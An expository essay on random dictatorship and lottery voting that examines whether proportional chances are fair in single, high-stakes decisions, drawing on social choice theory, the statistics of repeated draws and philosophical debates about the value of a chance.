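# Lottery fairness in one-off, irreversible and high-stakes collective decisions

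## Random dictatorship and the two kinds of fairness claimed for it

Under random dictatorship, every voter writes down a favourite option, one ballot is drawn at random, and the group adopts the option on that ballot. If 75 of 100 voters favour option A and 25 favour option B, A wins with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. The rule is also called random ballot or lottery voting. The name "random dictatorship" comes from economics and overstates the chosen voter's power, since each decision has its own draw and nobody knows who the "dictator" will be until then.

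The Athenians filled public offices by lot and, as Brandl, Brandt and Seedig recall in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), saw the practice as a principal mark of democracy. But a plain lottery ignores voters' preferences. It would give A and B an even chance each, whether B had 25 supporters or two. Majority rule would make A's win certain in both cases. Random dictatorship falls between the two. Each voter who switches from A to B raises B's chance by one percentage point, and neither side can be sure of winning unless everyone agrees.

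In the example, every voter has an equal chance, one in a hundred, of casting the deciding ballot. But voters are not equally likely to get what they want, since a supporter of A has a 75 percent chance and a supporter of B has a 25 percent chance. The voters who favour the same option form a faction, and factions have proportional chances when each one's probability of winning equals its share of the voters.

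### What Gibbard proved

Economists came to random dictatorship out of concern about tactical voting. Under plurality voting, a voter whose favourite has no hope of winning may do better by backing a tolerable front-runner. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which rules prevent tactical voting if they may use chance as well as votes. In his set-up, each voter ranks all the options without ties, and a rule turns the rankings into a probability for each option.

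A rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility (the sum of the values they put on each outcome, weighted by its probability) by submitting a false ranking. This must hold whatever the other ballots are, and for every set of values that fits the voter's true ranking. A rule is ex post efficient if Y has no chance of winning whenever every voter prefers X to Y. Gibbard showed, in a corollary he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, that with three or more options only random dictatorships are both strategyproof and ex post efficient.

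Random dictatorships are strategyproof and efficient. My ballot matters only if someone draws it, and in that case I want my real favourite at the top. An option that everyone ranks below some other option tops nobody's ballot, so it can't win. Showing that no other rule has both properties is harder. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules in which only one person's ballot counts and rules that confine the result to a fixed pair of options. Efficiency rules out the fixed pairs, because all the voters might prefer some third option to both members of the pair. That leaves lotteries over one-person rules, and efficiency requires each of those rules to give that person her first choice.

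Gibbard's result gives only limited support to the claim that lotteries are fair. A draw in which one voter holds half the tickets is also strategyproof and efficient, and so is a permanent dictatorship, in which one voter holds them all. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes that only the uniform version, with one ticket per voter, treats all voters equally. Equal treatment must therefore be required separately. The result also does not cover choices between two options, where majority rule is strategyproof and efficient, so it cannot be used to justify a lottery over A and B.

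Gibbard did not recommend random dictatorship either. He calls drawing a ballot from a hat an "unattractive" example, and he thought all the mixtures he had identified were "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. Brandl and colleagues view the result much more favorably. They say that the uniform rule, unlike a fixed dictatorship, is highly fair, and that procedures for assigning objects to people already use it.

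Adding a compromise option, C, to the example reveals a defect. Suppose every voter values their own favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and C at 0.8. C is nobody's first choice, so random dictatorship never selects it. Before the draw, A's supporters can expect 0.75 and B's supporters 0.25, so all 100 voters would rather have C for certain. Gibbard used a similar case to prove that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery everyone would trade away must make one fixed person dictator. The uniform rule treats voters equally and gives them no reason to misreport their preferences, but it sometimes passes over a compromise that everyone would prefer.

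### Saunders and the persistent minority

The moral case for the rule starts from a complaint about majority rule. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, imagines nine people with one vote each, five of whom always vote together. The other four get what they want only when the five want it too, and their votes never make a difference. A persistent minority, a faction that loses nearly every vote under majority rule, is not helped by the usual defence that coalitions shift and today's losers can hope to win tomorrow. Its members know the result in advance, and Saunders compares their position to being invited to settle a disagreement with a biased coin.

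Saunders's main example, adapted from the political theorist Peter Jones, is a society in which three quarters of the people are economizers, who want whatever is cheapest, and one quarter are aesthetes, who will pay more for beauty and a clean environment. The two groups disagree over matters such as pollution controls, street cleaning and tree planting. If four such decisions come up, the economizers win all four under majority rule, which seems unfair. Tossing a coin each time would give the aesthetes two wins on average, and taking turns would give them exactly two, which also seems wrong because they are only a quarter of the population. Saunders concludes that fairness here calls for proportionality. Ideally, the economizers would win three decisions and the aesthetes one. Where that isn't possible, he thinks proportional chances may be the best approximation, and lottery voting provides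 them. It gives the aesthetes a one-in-four chance on each decision, so they win one of the four on average but may win none.

He acknowledges that giving the minority a share of the wins reduces how often people get their way overall. If eight people split five to three on each of eight decisions and the five always win, people get their way 40 times in total, but the three never do. If the five win five decisions and the three win three, the total falls to 34, but everyone gets their way some of the time. The same loss occurs in a single vote. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, calculates that when three voters split two to one, the average chance of satisfaction is 2/3 under majority rule and 5/9 under the lottery. For the 75 and 25 voters above, the figures are 0.75 and 0.625. Brandt also warns that the draw may select an option that most people oppose and may even resist.

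In return, the lottery changes incentives before the vote. Under majority rule, a secure majority has no reason to court the minority, and a minority that grows from 10 to 20 percent gains nothing. Under lottery voting, that growth would double the minority's chance of winning, and the majority could reduce its own chance by ignoring people. Saunders counts this in the rule's favour because it gives every faction a motive to persuade. But he sees a case for the lottery only where a persistent minority would otherwise have no influence. Where majorities form afresh on each issue, he expects majority rule to be fair and to satisfy more people.

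### A fair chance and a fair share

The word "fair" covers two claims here. Ex ante fairness concerns the chances people have before the draw, and ex post fairness concerns what they have received once the draw or draws are over. In the vote between A and B, a single draw is fully fair ex ante. It can't be fair ex post, because one decision can't be divided 75 to 25, so one faction gets everything and the other gets nothing. A faction can win a proportional share, meaning a fraction of the decisions equal to its share of the voters, only over a series of decisions, and then only if the luck evens out.

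Amar (1984) makes both claims in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, the article that named the rule "lottery voting". In any one district, a candidate with 40 percent of the vote has a 40 percent chance of the seat. Across a legislature of 100 seats, a party with 5 percent support in every district has at least a 90 percent chance of winning between two and eight seats. Because the lottery is repeated across districts rather than over time, the legislature's actual membership roughly matches the vote, which no single district could achieve.

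Saunders distinguishes the two kinds of fairness and defends proportional chances, though he would also welcome proportional outcomes. He considers the objection that an unlucky minority might lose every draw, whereas a fixed rotation would guarantee it a turn. He answers that rotation would be impractical because factions change and each would scheme to have its turn fall on an important decision. More fundamentally, he argues that factions give up their claim to proportional outcomes in favour of proportional chances, and accept that they may end up with more or less than their share. A minority that has lost every previous draw still has a real chance in the next vote.

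He also suggests that lottery voting may bring about fairer outcomes, since over enough decisions each group will probably get its way some of the time. The economizers example seems persuasive largely because the aesthetes lose all four decisions, which looks like exclusion. If there were only one vote, about tree planting, and the three quarters who wanted to save the money won, the aesthetes would be a minority that lost a vote. They might still have a grievance, but only that they had no chance of winning, and philosophers disagree about what such a chance is worth to someone who then loses.

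### The condition that sympathetic writers attach

Several of the people who have worked hardest to defend lotteries raise this point themselves.

Brandl and colleagues connect the acceptability of lotteries with how often the group votes. If it votes rarely, they write, the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value, does not apply. Voters who dislike risk might then prefer a sure outcome even to a lottery with a better expected outcome. They say that using lotteries to elect the American president would be highly controversial, whereas a small group that votes repeatedly on where to hold its next meeting might welcome them. They also mention colleagues choosing a place for lunch and internet radio stations choosing the next song. This argument is more about what voters will accept than about what is fair. They also say that repeated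 lotteries guarantee ex ante fairness after any number of elections, which includes a single election. On their account, then, repetition must add something other than ex ante fairness.

Although Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, propose two voting methods that use chance to share out power, one adapted from work on fair division and one new, they attribute the proportional fairness of such methods to an average over many decisions. They remark that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. Flipping coins for the couple's many everyday decisions would be better, they argue, because the stakes are lower and the advantages level out over time.

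The example is useful because each spouse has an even chance in both the single toss and the many small ones, so unequal chances can't be what is wrong with the single toss. It is less helpful in identifying what is wrong, because a toss for control of the household happens only once and also has enormous stakes, and Heitzig and Simmons give both facts as reasons without separating them. They also criticize the daily coin flips, since a coin never finds a compromise. The two methods they propose aim to make the couple agree most of the time and toss only rarely.

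Amar likewise does not separate the two considerations. He argues that lottery voting suits a legislature but not the choice of a governor, because one person cannot be a cross-section of the public and the law of averages is "of no use". He adds that if 2 percent of voters support eccentrics, one eccentric among fifty legislators can do little harm, while an eccentric governor could paralyse the state.

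Saunders's conditions for lottery voting are mostly about stakes. He says it suits conflicts of interest better than disputes of fact, and suits cases where no option is objectively terrible. It is easier to justify when people trust one another and the stakes are low, as when friends pick a restaurant, though he wonders whether any kind of democracy works best under those conditions. He does not make the number of decisions a condition. In response to the worry that lotteries would produce inconsistent policies, he notes that some one-off decisions don't raise this problem, and he does not suggest that a lottery would be inappropriate for them. Still, his central case requires a history of votes, because a minority can only be persistent over a series of them. A single lottery might come at the end of such a history and be the minority's only chance of winning.

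These writers largely agree that lotteries should be kept for small and frequent decisions, but they give different reasons. Heitzig and Simmons hold that proportional fairness is an average over many decisions, which would mean that a faction that loses the only draw there will ever be has not received it. Saunders holds that fairness lies in the procedure. On that view the faction has received all the fairness it was due, and the reason to avoid lotteries for large, one-off decisions is risk. It therefore remains open whether repetition is necessary for the rule to be fair or only for it to be wise.

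## How repeated draws produce proportional shares, and how correlation prevents it

Saunders expects lottery voting to let every group get its way some of the time if there are enough decisions. How many are enough depends on what the group wants. A group needs few draws to avoid losing every time, but it can take hundreds to come close to an exact proportional share. A long list of decisions may also count as very few if one of them matters more than all the others or a single draw settles most of them.

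### How the share settles

Suppose a faction makes up a fraction p of the voters, and the group draws a fresh ballot at random for each of n decisions. The faction wins each decision with probability p, so its expected share of the wins is p however many decisions there are. Repeating the draw reduces the spread of its actual share around p.

A single score has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of wins in n draws has a variance of np(1 − p). To turn the number of wins into a share we divide it by n, which divides the variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical miss, is the square root of the variance:

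standard deviation of the share = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Four times as many draws therefore halve the typical miss. For a faction with a quarter of the voters, the arithmetic gives these figures:

| Draws | Expected wins | Standard deviation of wins | Standard deviation of share | Chance of no wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 43 points | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 22 points | 32% |
| 20 | 5 | 1.9 | 10 points | 0.3% |
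| 100 | 25 | 4.3 | 4.3 points | practically 0 |
| 400 | 100 | 8.7 | 2.2 points | practically 0 |

Four draws, the number in Saunders's example of the economizers and the aesthetes, do little to make shares proportional. By the same arithmetic, the aesthetes have a 42 percent chance of winning exactly one decision, their proportional share. They have a 32 percent chance of winning none and a 26 percent chance of winning two or more.

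A faction with 25 percent of the voters needs 11 draws to bring its chance of never winning below 5 percent. It needs about 289 draws for its share of wins to fall within 5 percentage points of 25 percent with 95 percent probability, because 1.96 standard deviations must come to no more than 0.05. A town that held one such vote a month would need 24 years to reach that number. A smaller faction, with 2 percent of the voters, needs 149 draws just to bring its chance of never winning below 5 percent.

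Later draws don't make up for earlier ones. Brandl and colleagues describe repeated lotteries as a "memoryless" process, meaning that past results have no effect on the next draw. If the quarter-sized faction loses the first ten decisions, its chance in the eleventh is still 25 percent. It can expect 22.5 wins after 100 decisions and 247.5 after 1,000, so on average it permanently stays 2.5 wins behind its proportional share. But its expected percentage of wins rises from 22.5 to 24.75, because the ten early losses become a smaller fraction of the total.

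### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

As a coin is tossed more times, the proportion of heads tends toward a half, but an exact split becomes less likely. The chance of an exact split is 50 percent with two tosses and about 0.06 percent with two million, when the number of heads typically misses a million by some 700. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson criticized a popular misreading of the law of large numbers. He wrote that people believe two million tosses are almost sure to give a million heads, although they know that two tosses may well not give one.

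The table shows the same pattern for lottery voting. Between 4 draws and 400, the standard deviation of the faction's share falls to a tenth of what it was, while the standard deviation of its number of wins grows tenfold. After 400 decisions, an unlucky faction may have about 91 wins instead of the expected 100, and each of the nine missing wins is a real loss to somebody. This shortfall is small if fairness means a proportional share. But if fairness means that the faction is owed particular wins, the typical shortfall grows with the number of draws.

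Samuelson was mainly arguing against a lunch colleague who had refused to bet $100 against his $200 on a coin toss. The colleague said he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he offered to take a hundred such bets because he thought the law of averages would make him almost sure to come out ahead. Samuelson agreed that the chance of a gain would be above 99 percent. He objected that the possible loss would grow to $10,000, and that a person who cares about expected utility cannot look only at the chance of winning.

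He then proved that if someone would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they could reach during a series of such bets, they should refuse the whole series. The proof works back from the end. Whatever has happened before the last bet, the person would rather stop than take it, so the series is better without it. The next-to-last bet then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier bet, back to the first.

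The condition about every level of wealth matters because, as Samuelson himself warned, someone who would accept the single bet when richer might sensibly take a long series of them. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a series of good bets that one would refuse singly is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, credits Ross and others with examples of people who maximize expected utility and behave this way. The theorem is valid, but it applies to fewer people than Samuelson's phrase "fallacy of large numbers" suggests.

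Brandl and colleagues claim that voters who dislike risk may reject a lottery when the group seldom votes. Frequent voting may make lotteries easier to accept, but that doesn't follow from the law of large numbers alone. In their lunch example, the draws are frequent, but each loss is also tiny. A faction that faces a hundred draws over grave matters risks a grave loss each time.

Samuelson advised dividing risks instead of adding them. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it can lose. The risk to each owner falls if the company also doubles the number of owners. He said his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2.

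Suppose a city using lottery voting has $100 million to spend, and one draw decides which faction controls it. A faction with a quarter of the votes can expect to control $25 million, with a standard deviation of about $43 million. If the city splits the money into a hundred projects of $1 million and holds a separate draw for each, the expectation is the same, but the standard deviation drops to about $4.3 million. If it instead holds separate draws for a hundred budgets of $100 million each, the standard deviation of the total rises to about $433 million. The faction's share of the money is equally steady in the last two cases, but only splitting the original budget reduces the variation in dollars.

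### When one decision outweighs the rest

In a simple count of wins, a vote on street cleaning matters as much as a vote on going to war. We can instead weight each decision by its portion of the total stakes, so that the weights add up to 1. The faction's share of the stakes is then the sum of the weights of the decisions it wins. Its expected share is still p. With independent draws, the variance is p(1 − p) multiplied by the sum of the squared weights.

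For n equally important decisions, the variance was p(1 − p)/n. The two expressions are equal when

n = 1/(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights. This n is the effective number of decisions, the number of independent, equally important draws that would leave the same spread in the faction's share.

Ten equal decisions each have a weight of 0.1, so the squared weights add up to 0.1 and the ten count as ten. If one decision carries 91 percent of the stakes and the other nine carry 1 percent each, the squares add up to 0.829 and the ten decisions count as about 1.2. The standard deviation of the quarter-sized faction's share is then 39 points, compared with 14 for ten equal decisions and 43 for a single one. The faction has a 94 percent chance of winning at least one of the ten decisions, but it also has a 75 percent chance of losing the largest, which would leave it with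 at most 9 percent of the stakes.

Adding more small decisions hardly helps. The effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the square of the largest weight, so if one decision carries half the stakes, the effective number is at most four. If ninety-nine small decisions share the other half, it is 3.96.

Factions may also disagree about the weights. Four decisions might matter equally to the majority, while for the minority one of them carries 70 percent of the stakes and the others 10 percent each. The series then counts as four decisions by the majority's weights and about 1.9 by the minority's. A record that looks balanced to the majority may look to the minority as if it depended mostly on a single draw.

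Independent draws have one advantage over taking turns, which Saunders thought would invite scheming over the agenda. If each decision gets a fresh draw and each side's support stays the same, moving an important vote to another date changes nobody's odds. Each faction's expected share of the stakes is proportional to its support, however the decisions are weighted. The weights affect only how far the actual share is likely to differ from the expected one.

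### When one draw settles many decisions

A faction's wins are positively correlated if winning one decision goes with winning others. Call the average correlation between pairs of decisions r. It is 0 when the result of one decision gives no clue to the result of another, and 1 when the two always go the same way. For n equally important decisions, correlation multiplies the variance of the faction's share by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of decisions becomes

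n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians call the multiplier a design effect. It arises when they interview people in clusters, because ten members of one household are likely to resemble each other, so they reveal less about the country than ten strangers would.

Even a modest correlation greatly reduces the effective number of decisions. By this formula, 100 decisions with r = 0.2 are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. The quarter-sized faction's share then has a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 4.3 if the draws were independent. Adding 900 more decisions with the same correlation raises the effective number only to 4.98. It never exceeds 1/r, which here is five, however long the series.

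A correlation of about 0.2 can arise in different ways. One town might have a one-in-five chance of letting a single ballot settle all 100 decisions, and otherwise draw a separate ballot for each. The correlation between any two decisions is exactly 0.2. Another town might draw five officeholders in turn, each of whom makes 20 decisions in line with their faction. Decisions by the same officeholder always go the same way and decisions by different officeholders are independent, so the average correlation is about 0.19.

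Both towns have an effective number of about five, but a faction's chance of winning nothing differs between them. In the first town, a faction with a quarter of the voters has a 15 percent chance of losing everything, nearly all of which comes from the case where one ballot decides everything. In the second, the chance is 24 percent, since the faction must miss out on all five offices. With 100 independent draws, the chance would be negligible. The effective number measures how much the shares vary, but not how much of that variation comes from complete defeat rather than mild bad luck.

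The ceiling of 1/r holds only if each new decision is as strongly correlated with the old ones as those are with each other. If the second town draws a sixth officeholder for another 20 decisions, it gains a new draw, and its 120 decisions count as six draws. In the first town, if the one ballot also governs all later decisions, more votes won't add any draws.

The most obvious source of correlation is a single officeholder who decides many questions, and its strength depends on how opinion divides. If people who disagree about taxes often agree about schools, the person drawn may side with one group on the first question and a different group on the second, which shares out the wins to some extent. But a persistent minority votes together on nearly everything, so the officeholder sides with it on nearly everything or hardly anything, and r is close to 1. Saunders recommends lottery voting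 for societies with persistent minorities, and drawing one ruler instead of holding many separate ballots would remove most of what these societies gain from repetition.

Decisions that depend on each other are another source of correlation. Saunders imagines a government that can afford any two of three policies: lower taxes, more spending on education and more spending on defence. He uses the example to show that majority rule can also produce contradictions, since a different majority may favour each policy. Separate lotteries could likewise choose all three. The government could avoid this by drawing once among the pairs it can afford, but it would then have one draw instead of three.

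Saunders advises settling two policies in one vote if neither is worth doing without the other. If the second policy merely goes well with the first, he would hold separate votes and announce the first result before people vote on the second. Voters could then take that result into account, though the odds in the second draw would depend on it. Saunders suspects that sharing out the wins unavoidably means giving up some consistency. Policy would be most consistent if one group decided everything. Each policy that a government adds to a bundle for the sake of coherence reduces the effective number of draws by one.

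Voting again on the same question doesn't solve the problem either. Amar rejects lotteries for individual bills in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* because the losers could resubmit their proposal the next day, and a ban on resubmission would be hard to enforce. Each new draw replaces the earlier result, so the factions divide the time during which their policies are in force. Saunders suggests protecting each policy for a period that the voters choose. This makes policy more stable but leaves fewer draws. With a ten-year period, there are only three draws in thirty years, and a minority with a quarter of the votes has a 42 percent chance of never seeing its policy adopted in that time.

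### A legislature and a single office

Elections to a legislature avoid most of these problems, because each district has its own draw and each seat carries roughly the same weight. Amar calculated that a party with 5 percent support in each of 100 districts would have less than a 0.6 percent chance of winning no seats. Its chance of winning no seats in two consecutive elections would be about 36 in a million.

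By the same arithmetic, a party with 10 percent of the vote in every district could expect 43.5 of the 435 seats in the United States House of Representatives, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. In about 95 percent of elections it would win between 31 and 56 seats. If the country drew one ballot to choose a president, the same party would have a 10 percent chance of winning the office and would otherwise win nothing. The standard deviation of its share would be 30 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the House. The thousands of decisions a president takes do not reduce this variation if they all follow from that one draw.

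This calculation requires the draws to be independent, but voters' opinions need not be. A scandal might halve the party's support in every district at once. The party would then win fewer seats, as it should, but the 435 draws would still be independent, so its share of seats would still be close to its new share of support.

Districts don't have to be alike. Amar points out that a party's result varies less when its supporters live close together. If they are the only voters in five of 100 equal districts and live nowhere else, the party wins exactly five seats every time. In a case with two districts and 10 percent support in each, the variance is 0.09 per district, or 0.18 in total. With 20 percent in one and none in the other, the total is 0.16, although the party can expect the same number of seats. Politicians who redraw the boundaries can therefore change how much a party's result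 varies but not how many seats it should expect, provided the districts have equal numbers of voters. Amar saw this as a cure for gerrymandering, the drawing of boundaries to favour one party.

Averaging over many draws gives a minority a proportional share of the seats but not of the decisions, because it also restores majority rule over the laws. Amar wants the legislature to pass bills by majority rule and admits that minorities may be outvoted there. Suppose a quarter of the voters in every district form a persistent minority, and representatives vote with their factions. The minority would control a one-member legislature 25 percent of the time. It would have a majority 16 percent of the time with three members, 5 percent with nine members, and less than once in ten million elections with 100 members.

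Amar replies that a minority with seats can bargain and argue with other legislators, which it can hardly do with the whole electorate. He also counts it as a merit that the median legislator's view would change little from one election to the next, keeping laws stable. Both are reasons to favour his scheme, but neither would give the minority the proportional share of decisions that Saunders wanted for the aesthetes. That would require separate draws on the decisions themselves.

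Amar remarks that a jury is too small for the law of averages to make it representative in the way a legislature can be. A group that makes up a quarter of the population has about a 3 percent chance of being absent from a randomly chosen jury of twelve, and about an 18 percent chance with a jury of six.

### Draws that balance each other

Many independent draws are enough to produce proportional shares if no small number of them dominates the stakes. Independence isn't necessary, though people often say it is. If winning one decision makes a faction less likely to win the next, the correlation r is negative, and the faction's share settles faster than it would with independent draws.

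A pack of four cards can guarantee proportional shares when a minority has a quarter of the votes. One card stands for the minority and three stand for the majority. One card is dealt for each decision and not put back. Before the deal, the minority has a 25 percent chance of winning any given decision, as under random dictatorship, but after four decisions it has won exactly one. The correlation between decisions is −1/3, so with four decisions the multiplier 1 + (n − 1)r is zero.

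The idea comes up in apportionment, which divides the seats of a legislature among states or parties. The exact shares are seldom whole numbers. After the 2020 census, New York was entitled to 26.56 seats in the House and received 26, although 89 more residents would have earned it a 27th. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022), in *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*, argue for settling such fractions by chance. They note that under a fixed rule a state entitled to 1.5 seats might get one seat every time, only two-thirds of its due, while a lottery would give it an average of 1.5.

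In 2004 the mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed a random method for allocating seats among states. It puts the states in random order and lays them end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to the number of seats it is due. The line starts at a random point between 0 and 1, and each state receives one seat for every whole number that falls within its stretch. On average every state gets exactly its due, and each allocation is always that number rounded up or down. Statisticians call the underlying technique systematic sampling. An everyday example is picking a random name near the top of a list and then taking every tenth name after it.

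The same line can represent a series of decisions, where each decision takes up a length equal to the faction's share of the vote. A faction with a quarter of the vote then wins every fourth decision from a random start. In ten decisions it wins two or three, with equal probability, and the standard deviation of its share is 5 points. With independent draws the standard deviation would be 14 points, and it would take 75 draws to reduce it to 5. From the fourteenth decision onwards, the faction's share is always within 5 points of 25 percent. Independent draws needed about 289 decisions to achieve that with 95 percent probability.

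Grimmett's method first gives each state its due share of seats, rounded down, and then hands out the leftover seats by lottery, with each state's chance of an extra seat equal to its leftover fraction. *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (2024) notes that infinitely many lotteries fit this description. *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (2026) classes such methods with "best-of-both-worlds" fair division, which aims at fairness both before and after the draw.

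Gölz and colleagues developed a more powerful version, which they call cumulative rounding. It builds on a way of turning fractions into yes-or-no results without changing anyone's chances. A minority with a 0.25 chance on each of four decisions shows how such a procedure can work:

1. Toss a fair coin to move the second decision's chance onto the first, or the first's onto the second. One of them now has a chance of 0.5 and the other has none.
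2. Combine the 0.5 with the third decision's 0.25. With probability 2/3 the decision holding the 0.5 gets the whole 0.75, and with probability 1/3 the third decision does.
3. Combine the 0.75 with the fourth decision's 0.25 in the same way, using odds of three to one. One decision now has a chance of 1, and the minority wins it.

Each step leaves the average chance of every decision unchanged. The first decision, for instance, ends up as the winner with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The total also stays the same, so there is always exactly one win. Gölz and colleagues proved that a more elaborate version works for any number of factions, even if their sizes differ from one decision to the next. Each faction has exactly its proportional chance on every decision, and after every decision its running total of wins equals its exact entitlement rounded up or down.

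They suggest using cumulative rounding for the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. Hubertus Buchstein and Michael Hein proposed a weighted lottery to choose which countries nominate commissioners, but their own simulations showed that some countries might go without one for a long time. Cumulative rounding would prevent these long gaps without changing any country's chances.

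These methods have several of the problems Saunders found in rotation. With the four cards, a minority that wins the first decision knows it will lose the next three. The majority also knows this and can save its important business for those three votes. Cumulative rounding also needs the sizes of the factions at the start, but real factions grow, split and dissolve. With only two factions, Grimmett's line avoids this problem because the group can extend the line after each vote.

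But the line gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose people have worked out where it started and the minority's running total is 3.9. With its usual quarter of the vote, the minority would pass 4 on the next decision and win it. If that decision is trivial, enough of its members could vote with the majority to cut the minority's share to 5 percent. The total would then reach only 3.95, and the minority would instead win the following decision, which it may care about far more. Independent draws remove this incentive, because a ballot affects only the decision for which it was cast. A group that balances its draws may therefore lose the honest voting that made random dictatorship attractive to economists.

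Balancing can't overcome very unequal stakes either. In the earlier example of ten decisions, one carries 91 percent of the stakes. The best arrangement for the quarter-sized faction would give it none of the small decisions when it wins the big one, and three of the nine when it loses. It would still have a 25 percent chance on every decision, but its share of the stakes would be either 91 percent or 3 percent, and the standard deviation of that share would fall only from 39 points to 38. A single decision can't be balanced against others, so any rule that gives the faction a 25 percent chance leaves the standard deviation at 43 points.

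## Whether a chance is fair when there is only one draw

If a one-off lottery is fair to a quarter of the voters even when they lose, it must be because they had a 25 percent chance of winning. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what such a chance is worth. In most of their examples, two people need the same indivisible thing, and the loser cannot be compensated later.

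### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive utilitarianism from axioms of rational choice. He assumed that each person has coherent preferences over risky prospects, that an impartial observer has equally coherent preferences for society, and that the observer respects unanimous preferences. He proved the observer must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. In 1967 Peter Diamond rejected one of the coherence conditions. Henning recounts their dispute in *From Choice to Chance?* as part of a wider attack on the idea that morality ever requires a lottery.

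Diamond's example has two people, Ann and Ben, and one good that they can't divide. The good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and going without it is worth 0. If Harsanyi's observer gives it to Ann, the total is 1. If he tosses a fair coin, Ann and Ben can each expect 0.5, and the total is again 1, so he must be indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben "a fair shake".

He rejected independence, the condition that two equally good prospects remain equally good after each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions. The observer has no reason to favour either person, so "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" are equally good. Mixing each of them at even odds with "Ann gets it" produces two new prospects. The first gives the good to Ann for certain, and the second is the coin toss. By independence, these are equally good too. Anyone who prefers the toss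 therefore ranks a mixture above both of the outcomes it combines.

Harsanyi insisted that indifference was the right attitude. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, kept the axiom but described the outcomes more fully. "Ben loses a fair toss" then differs from "Ben loses because someone chose Ann without a toss", so the observer can rank them differently. But this works only if losing without a chance is worse than losing with one, which Harsanyi denied.

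Diamond's example involves only one coin toss, and many people share his reaction to it. Its support for lottery voting is less direct, because in his example one person gets the good whether or not the coin is tossed. In the vote between A and B, random dictatorship lowers the average number of people who get their way from 75 to 62.5. Someone who agrees with Diamond must still decide whether giving B's 25 supporters a chance justifies that loss.

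### Claims that the group cannot all meet

Broome explains the appeal of the toss by distinguishing people's claims to a good from other reasons for giving it to them. On his account, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, some unfairness is unavoidable because only one can get it. But an equal chance gives each what Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", so he defends the lottery as partly fair. The chance must also be real. Spiekermann (2021) notes in *Good reasons for losers* that, for Broome, a candidate has a complaint if her winning was "never on the cards".

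Broome's reason for using a lottery is stronger for a single decision than for a long series. A chance is a substitute, to be offered when people can't share the good itself. Over many decisions they can share the wins, as with the pack of four cards, so independent draws give a faction only a chance of something that could have been shared.

Broome's principle does not settle how large a faction's chance should be. Philosophers have debated a similar question about whether to rescue one person or five others. John Taurek said he would toss a coin, which gives all six people a 50 percent chance. T. M. Scanlon would save the five, because the additional people could reasonably object to a procedure in which their presence made no difference. Others favour a weighted lottery, which would give the five a five-in-six chance.

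Saunders sees the same three possibilities in voting: a coin toss between the options, majority rule and random dictatorship. If every voter had an equal claim to get their way, the coin toss would be the fairest, since it gives each of them a 50 percent chance. He rejects it because he thinks democracy owes people equal respect as agents rather than equal satisfaction, so their equal claim is to influence the decision. Random dictatorship meets that claim, even in a single vote, by giving each voter one ballot in the draw.

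### Whether a chance is a benefit

David Wasserman put the main objection into the title of a 1996 article, "Let Them Eat Chances". A hungry person who draws a losing ticket has no more to eat than one who never had a ticket, so handing out tickets does not share the food. According to Spiekermann, Wasserman instead values lotteries as an expression of the allocator's impartiality, and considers them appropriate only for breaking ties between exactly equal claims. That view supports a coin toss between two patients with the same need, but not a lottery with odds of 75 to 25.

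Saunders has argued elsewhere that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Henning replies with an example in which several hungry people want one can of food. Under one procedure, everyone first receives a can opener and then somebody allocates the can. Under another, whoever gets the can gets an opener with it. Once the first procedure has begun, everyone has good reason to want an opener. But they have no reason to prefer that procedure to the other, and a person who has an opener without the can has gained nothing. Chances may be similar, in that people want them if there is a lottery but have no reason to want a lottery.

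Henning also asks whether Ben, who needs rescuing, should pay to have a coin decide his fate. Otherwise the rescuer will save whoever's name is already written on a piece of paper, and Ben has no idea whose name it is. Ben puts his prospect of survival at 50 percent either way. If the coin's chance were an additional benefit, Ben would have to count that prospect and then add something for the chance, which Henning calls double counting. Ben might even prefer the coin when he thought the paper slightly more likely to name him.

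Henning's argument is a strong one against the view that a chance makes people better off. A defender of Broome could say that the chance shows respect for Ben's claim without improving his life. Henning answers that the surrogate account was supposed to explain how a chance satisfies a claim to be saved, and a chance can only satisfy Ben's claim by serving his interest in being saved.

Henning's next argument is weaker. Suppose Ben loses the toss, and the authorities offer to cancel it and hold another with worse odds. Ben would gladly accept, although cancelling the first toss means he never really had a 50 percent chance. Henning infers that the earlier chance is worthless to him. But Ben's choice shows only that he cares more about surviving than about having been treated fairly.

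Supporters of B who lose the only draw live under the same policy as they would if B had never had a chance. If the lottery was fair to them, it was fair because of how the group treated them, since they received nothing else from it.

### Impartial procedures

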